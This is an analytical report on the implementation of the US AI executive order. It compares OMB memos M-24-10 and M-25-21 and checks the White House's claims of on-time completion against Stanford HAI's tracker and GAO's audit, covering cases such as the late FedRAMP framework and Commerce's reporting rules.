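Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that M-24-10 and its safeguards remained in effect after the order ended. OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025.

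In the White House's announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Officials now wanted chief AI officers to be "change agents and AI advocates", according to the news site MeriTalk. But OMB kept much of the old structure, as comparing M-24-10 with the text in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) shows.

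| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Required | Kept, with a slightly lower minimum grade at smaller agencies |
| Governance boards at major agencies | Required | Kept |
| Public plans and lists of AI uses | Required | Kept |
| AI needing safeguards | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | One category, "high-impact" |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
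| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Kept, "when appropriate" |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required for AI affecting rights | No separate requirement |
| Telling people about adverse decisions | Required for AI affecting rights | Dropped |
| Opting out of AI | Required where practicable for AI affecting rights | Dropped, except in some pilots |

OMB's rules still require agencies to consider the effects on civil rights before using high-impact AI, describe any data on legally protected groups, and watch for violations of the law. But they no longer specifically require agencies to check whether a system works noticeably worse for one group, which can happen without clearly breaking the law.

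M-25-21 also moved some decisions down the hierarchy. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide that a use on OMB's list of presumed risks did not need safeguards, and the officer had to report this to OMB within 30 days. Another official can now make that decision if they notify the officer in writing, and OMB receives it only on request. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards if the officer approves them. These changes should let agencies try out AI more quickly, but they also make it easier for an agency to misclassify a risky use without anyone outside noticing.

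In 2026, M-25-21 still required agencies to have chief AI officers. The safeguards deadline had moved back by 16 months, to 3 April 2026. By then agencies had to document their safeguards and be ready to show them to OMB, but they did not have to publish the documents, so it is hard to tell from outside how many met the deadline. They do have to publish summaries of waivers and of decisions to treat a listed use as low-impact, along with their yearly lists of AI uses. The compliance plans have a firmer legal basis because OMB ties them to a 2020 act of Congress, and agencies must renew them every two years until 2036.

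## What the White House claimed and what outsiders could confirm

In 2024 the White House published five fact sheets on the order's progress, and in each it reported that agencies had finished the latest batch of tasks. Stanford researchers and GAO both checked part of that record. The Stanford team went through the order line by line but relied almost entirely on public evidence. GAO could ask agencies for internal documents, but it looked at only 13 tasks.

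### The five fact sheets

| Date | Main claim |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2024 | Agencies reported completing all 90-day actions |
| 28 March 2024 | Agencies reported completing all 150-day actions |
| 29 April 2024 | Agencies reported completing all 180-day actions on schedule |
| 26 July 2024 | Agencies reported completing all 270-day actions on schedule |
| 30 October 2024 | Agencies completed every action due in the first year on schedule |

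The first four claims rest on agencies' own accounts. In January the White House wrote that agencies had "reported" completing the work, and officials used the same word in March, April and July. In October the White House dropped the word and announced the result as fact, without describing any check on what agencies had reported.

The White House's claims about timing also grew stronger. The January announcement and *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy* (2024), in March, called the work complete but did not say that all of it was on time. In April, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) said that agencies had finished every 90-day, 120-day and 150-day action on time. In July, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) extended this claim to every task required by then.

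The White House did not promise a full list in any of the sheets. It described its tables as a summary of "many of the activities", and Stanford HAI found at least four tasks due by 27 April on which the White House had made no specific statement. Three concerned immigration and recruiting experts from abroad. The fourth was a proposed rule on how foreign resellers of US cloud services should verify their customers, which Commerce had published three months early.

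The lists also included work that was not yet due. MeriTalk reported that, of the 29 actions on January's list, three were ahead of schedule and seven had no deadline.

At least one agency probably finished a task late, judging by the White House's own descriptions. The Defense Department was due to complete a software-security pilot in April, but in that month's fact sheet the White House credited it only with progress. Homeland Security announced in April that it had completed its pilot. In July the White House said that both departments had reported their findings, and described their earlier work as steps to "advance such pilots within 180 days".

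### First reactions

At a hearing in December 2023, Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on government technology, called the order a "massive laundry list". She doubted that agencies would keep to the timetable "because their track record is pretty useless", MeriTalk reported.

When the January fact sheet came out, Tom Oliver of the contractor GDIT told MeriTalk that the order had "gotten off to a great start". GDIT was helping agencies complete their infrastructure risk assessments, so it was not a neutral source. Other early coverage mostly repeated the official account. Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) attributed the claim to the White House in its headline, and the law firm Baker Botts published a list of the agencies the White House had named.

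### How Stanford checked the claims

Stanford's researchers published their first check in February 2024. For each requirement, they recorded what the White House said, what the responsible agency said, and what they could confirm from official documents, announcements and independent reporting. They did not accept a fact sheet as proof of the claims in it.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) used three ratings for the order's tasks. "Implemented" meant there was enough public evidence of full implementation. "Not verifiably implemented" meant conclusive evidence could not be found. "In progress" covered tasks that agencies had only partly completed, tasks where the extent of progress was unclear, and tasks that needed continuing work.

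The researchers matched the White House's 29 January actions to 31 requirements in their tracker and rated them as follows:

| Rating | Due by day 90 | Due later or without a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 11 | 4 |
| In progress | 8 | 5 |
| Not verifiably implemented | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 10 |

They also found early work on eight requirements that the White House had not mentioned.

Stanford published two different percentages based on the middle column. Of the 21 tasks that were due, 11 were implemented, or 52 percent, which is the figure in Stanford HAI's later summary page, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. The February article also counted the eight tasks in progress and called the total of 19 a "90 percent success rate".

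The lower figure is the better test of the White House's claim that the tasks were complete. Agencies did not necessarily fail to do the other 48 percent, since some tasks could hardly have earned the top rating by day 90. For example, the State Department had to make enough visa appointments available for AI experts, and Stanford marked this "in progress" partly because the department had to keep doing it.

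By day 180, Stanford researchers could confirm 49 of 69 requirements, or 71 percent. That total equals the 21 deadlines they had counted in the first 90 days plus the 48 in the next 90, so they seem to have taken the White House's general claim to cover every task due, including those it had not listed.

Many of the unconfirmed tasks did not have to leave a public record. The State Department had to consider new criteria for its list of skills that affect whether some exchange visitors must return home for two years. The White House said that the department had "evaluated steps" for doing so, but Stanford found no other evidence of this. The Labor Department had to give the president a report on helping workers displaced by AI, and the only evidence that it did was the White House's statement.

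The Stanford researchers were sometimes generous in judging whether agencies had completed a task. The order required the Labor Department to publish advice for employers that covered at least the risk of AI displacing workers. The researchers marked this task "implemented" based on a question-and-answer web page for federal contractors, though they noted that the page did not mention job displacement. They also accepted evidence that other outsiders could not easily check. They confirmed that the Department of Health and Human Services had an active AI task force partly through their own contact with the department.

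The 71 percent therefore shows how much a well-informed outsider could confirm, with some allowance for judgment. It is not a strict minimum or an estimate of how much agencies had actually finished.

The researchers last updated the ratings on 18 June 2024, more than five weeks before the 270-day deadline. Readers therefore cannot use the tracker to check the July claim, or the part of the October claim that covers later tasks. The researchers did not resume the line-by-line check in their January 2025 study of AI leadership and compliance plans.

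Despite the gaps, the Stanford researchers viewed the government's progress favorably overall, writing that it was moving quickly and more openly than under earlier AI orders. In December 2022 they had found "weak and inconsistent implementation" of two orders and a law from Trump's first term. They credited Biden's order with clearer tasks, named officials and timetables.

### GAO's audit

GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), published in September, rated all 13 tasks in its sample "fully implemented" as of June. That rating required evidence that the agency had satisfied the whole requirement. Evidence for only part of it would have earned "partially implemented".

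The tasks came from the order's sections on managing AI in government, hiring, and implementation. They included setting up the White House AI Council and a talent task force, issuing OMB's rules on agencies' use of AI, and giving agencies faster ways to hire. There is solid evidence that much of this was done. For instance, the Office of Personnel Management issued a memorandum on hiring powers on 29 December 2023 and another on pay on 27 February 2024.

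In other cases GAO relied on officials' accounts or accepted modest evidence. The order required the Technology Modernization Board, which helps decide which government technology projects receive money from a central fund, to consider giving priority to AI. Officials told GAO that the board had discussed this at two meetings in November 2023. GAO counted the requirement as fully met, since the board only had to consider the idea. By June 2024, six agencies had submitted AI proposals to the board.

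The rating for OMB's instructions on listing agencies' uses of AI is harder to justify. GAO cited instructions that OMB had issued in early 2023, months before Biden signed the order, and a March 2024 draft update that OMB expected to finish by the end of the year. GAO's table gives no due date for this task, although the audit was meant to cover tasks due by the end of March.

The sample also favored tasks that the White House could control. All 13 belonged to a few central offices that manage the rest of the government, and none concerned testing models, biological risks or civil rights. The perfect score is good evidence that those offices did their assigned work, but it cannot support a claim about more than 100 tasks.

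GAO's other work gives reasons to be cautious about agencies' self-reporting. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting earlier AI requirements. By August 2024, three agencies had carried out a total of four. In February 2024, GAO reported that Homeland Security's list of its AI uses for cybersecurity was inaccurate, and that the department had not checked whether everything listed was AI.

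### A cloud-security framework five months late

One task in GAO's sample contradicts the White House's claim that agencies met every deadline. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FedRAMP, which reviews the security of cloud services before agencies use them. The order gave GSA 90 days to "develop and issue" a framework for prioritizing new technologies in these reviews, starting with generative AI tools for chatting, writing and debugging code, and making images.

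On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, GSA released a draft of FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), marked "draft pre-decisional". GSA received more than 200 comments in less than two months and published the final framework on 27 June, according to its *Making access to AI a priority* (2024). Cloud companies could not apply for priority until that day.

MeriTalk reported in January that GSA's draft met the order's goal, which it described as releasing a "draft framework" within 90 days. The order did not use the word "draft". The White House seems to have counted the draft as completing the task too, since Baker Botts' *White House AI Executive Order Completed Agency Actions* includes GSA among the agencies credited in January. The April claim that agencies had completed every 90-day action on time necessarily included the framework.

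GAO rated the task "fully implemented" even though it listed the deadline as January and the date of issue as 27 June. Its scale measured whether an agency had met a requirement and had no separate mark for lateness, so the ratings do not show that agencies were on time.

The framework was five months late, and the White House should have said so. GSA had good reason to consult companies before settling the rules, and 90 days left little time for that.

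The order required the framework to last at least two years, which would have meant until June 2026. FedScoop reported that GSA later switched to accepting applications continuously. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced a new scheme that prioritizes conversational AI services for federal workers.

### Reports from AI developers

Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from owners of large computing clusters and from model developers. The developers' reports had to cover their training plans, security measures and test results. On 26 January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department was using the Defense Production Act to survey companies that train large language models. Three days later, the White House listed the task as complete.

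Stanford researchers marked both reporting duties "in progress". Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to report, and Raimondo had not explicitly mentioned computing clusters. They argued that full implementation would require Commerce to keep collecting and evaluating the information, especially as companies, lobbyists and some members of Congress were resisting.

The two positions are compatible. Commerce may well have imposed the duty within 90 days, as required, but the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", and one survey could not show that they would continue. In October the White House added that companies had told Commerce about their safety tests, large computing clusters and plans to train powerful models. It did not name the companies or say how many had reported.

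Commerce did not propose a rule for regular reports until September 2024, more than seven months after the White House had called the task complete. The rule, which would have required companies to report every quarter, was still not final when Trump revoked the order.

The January 2024 proposal on foreign customers of US cloud companies also remained unfinished. It would have required reporting on large models that could be used in cyberattacks and let the Commerce Secretary restrict customers in certain foreign jurisdictions.

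Stanford marked the cloud task "implemented" because the order required only a proposal. The non-binding proposal therefore got a higher rating than a reporting requirement that some companies were apparently already following. The ratings depend on the wording of each task, so they are a poor guide to how much the task changed.

In his January 2025 order, Trump told agencies that could not immediately undo work conflicting with his new AI policy to grant whatever exemptions the law allowed in the meantime, according to the text reposted by CustomsMobile. Such exemptions could have helped companies subject to the existing reporting duty. The two proposed rules needed no exemptions because Commerce could stop them by not finalizing them. It is unclear whether Commerce formally withdrew either one.

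Trump's order of June 2026 relies on voluntary cooperation. The National Security Agency will decide which models are capable enough to be covered, according to Defense One (2026). An earlier draft set the period of early government access at 90 days rather than 30, but the industry feared product delays, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

### The national security memorandum

The order's main requirements excluded much of the government's military and intelligence work, which Biden planned to cover in a separate memorandum. The national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy had until 26 July 2024 to oversee its drafting and submit a proposed version to the president. The memorandum had to guide defense and intelligence agencies in using AI, including how to manage risks to people's rights and safety. It also had to address foreign adversaries' use of AI.

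Biden issued the memorandum in October, about three months later. The order set a deadline for the proposal but none for the president's decision, so the gap does not show that the officials were late. The White House's July claim covered only the delivery of a draft from presidential advisers to the president, which no outsider could observe. Stanford had stopped updating its tracker by then and left the entry blank.

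The published memorandum shows that the officials produced a proposal, but it doesn't show when Biden received it. The White House's October fact sheet listed the memorandum itself as an accomplishment, which was more than the order had required. The memorandum led to further work, including a framework for managing AI risks in national security. It also directed the government to work with allies on international rules for AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI*.

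### When secrecy was justified

Stanford's researchers accepted that agencies sometimes had good reasons to withhold information. Details of the infrastructure risk assessments could help an attacker, and even naming the agencies that had not finished theirs might reveal which were unprepared. The researchers also acknowledged that the order's short deadlines left agencies little time to document their work for the public.

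Outside auditors can check some work that agencies keep secret, but only if they have access and time. GAO's later review of the infrastructure assessments, for example, described their shortcomings without naming the sectors.

Security concerns also do not explain all the gaps. A White House fact sheet said in January 2024 that the Transportation Department had set up a "Cross-Modal Executive Working Group" on AI and asked several advisory bodies for advice on using AI safely in transport. Stanford could find no specific information about either step elsewhere. Announcing that a working group existed, or that a committee had received a request, would have posed little security risk and taken little time.

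Sometimes the information may have been public but hard to find. Many agencies had web pages about AI, but some had not updated theirs in years. Stanford suggested a central website covering all the government's work on AI policy. AI.gov had served that purpose for earlier orders, but by February 2024 the government was using it mainly to advertise AI jobs and collect public comments on draft rules.
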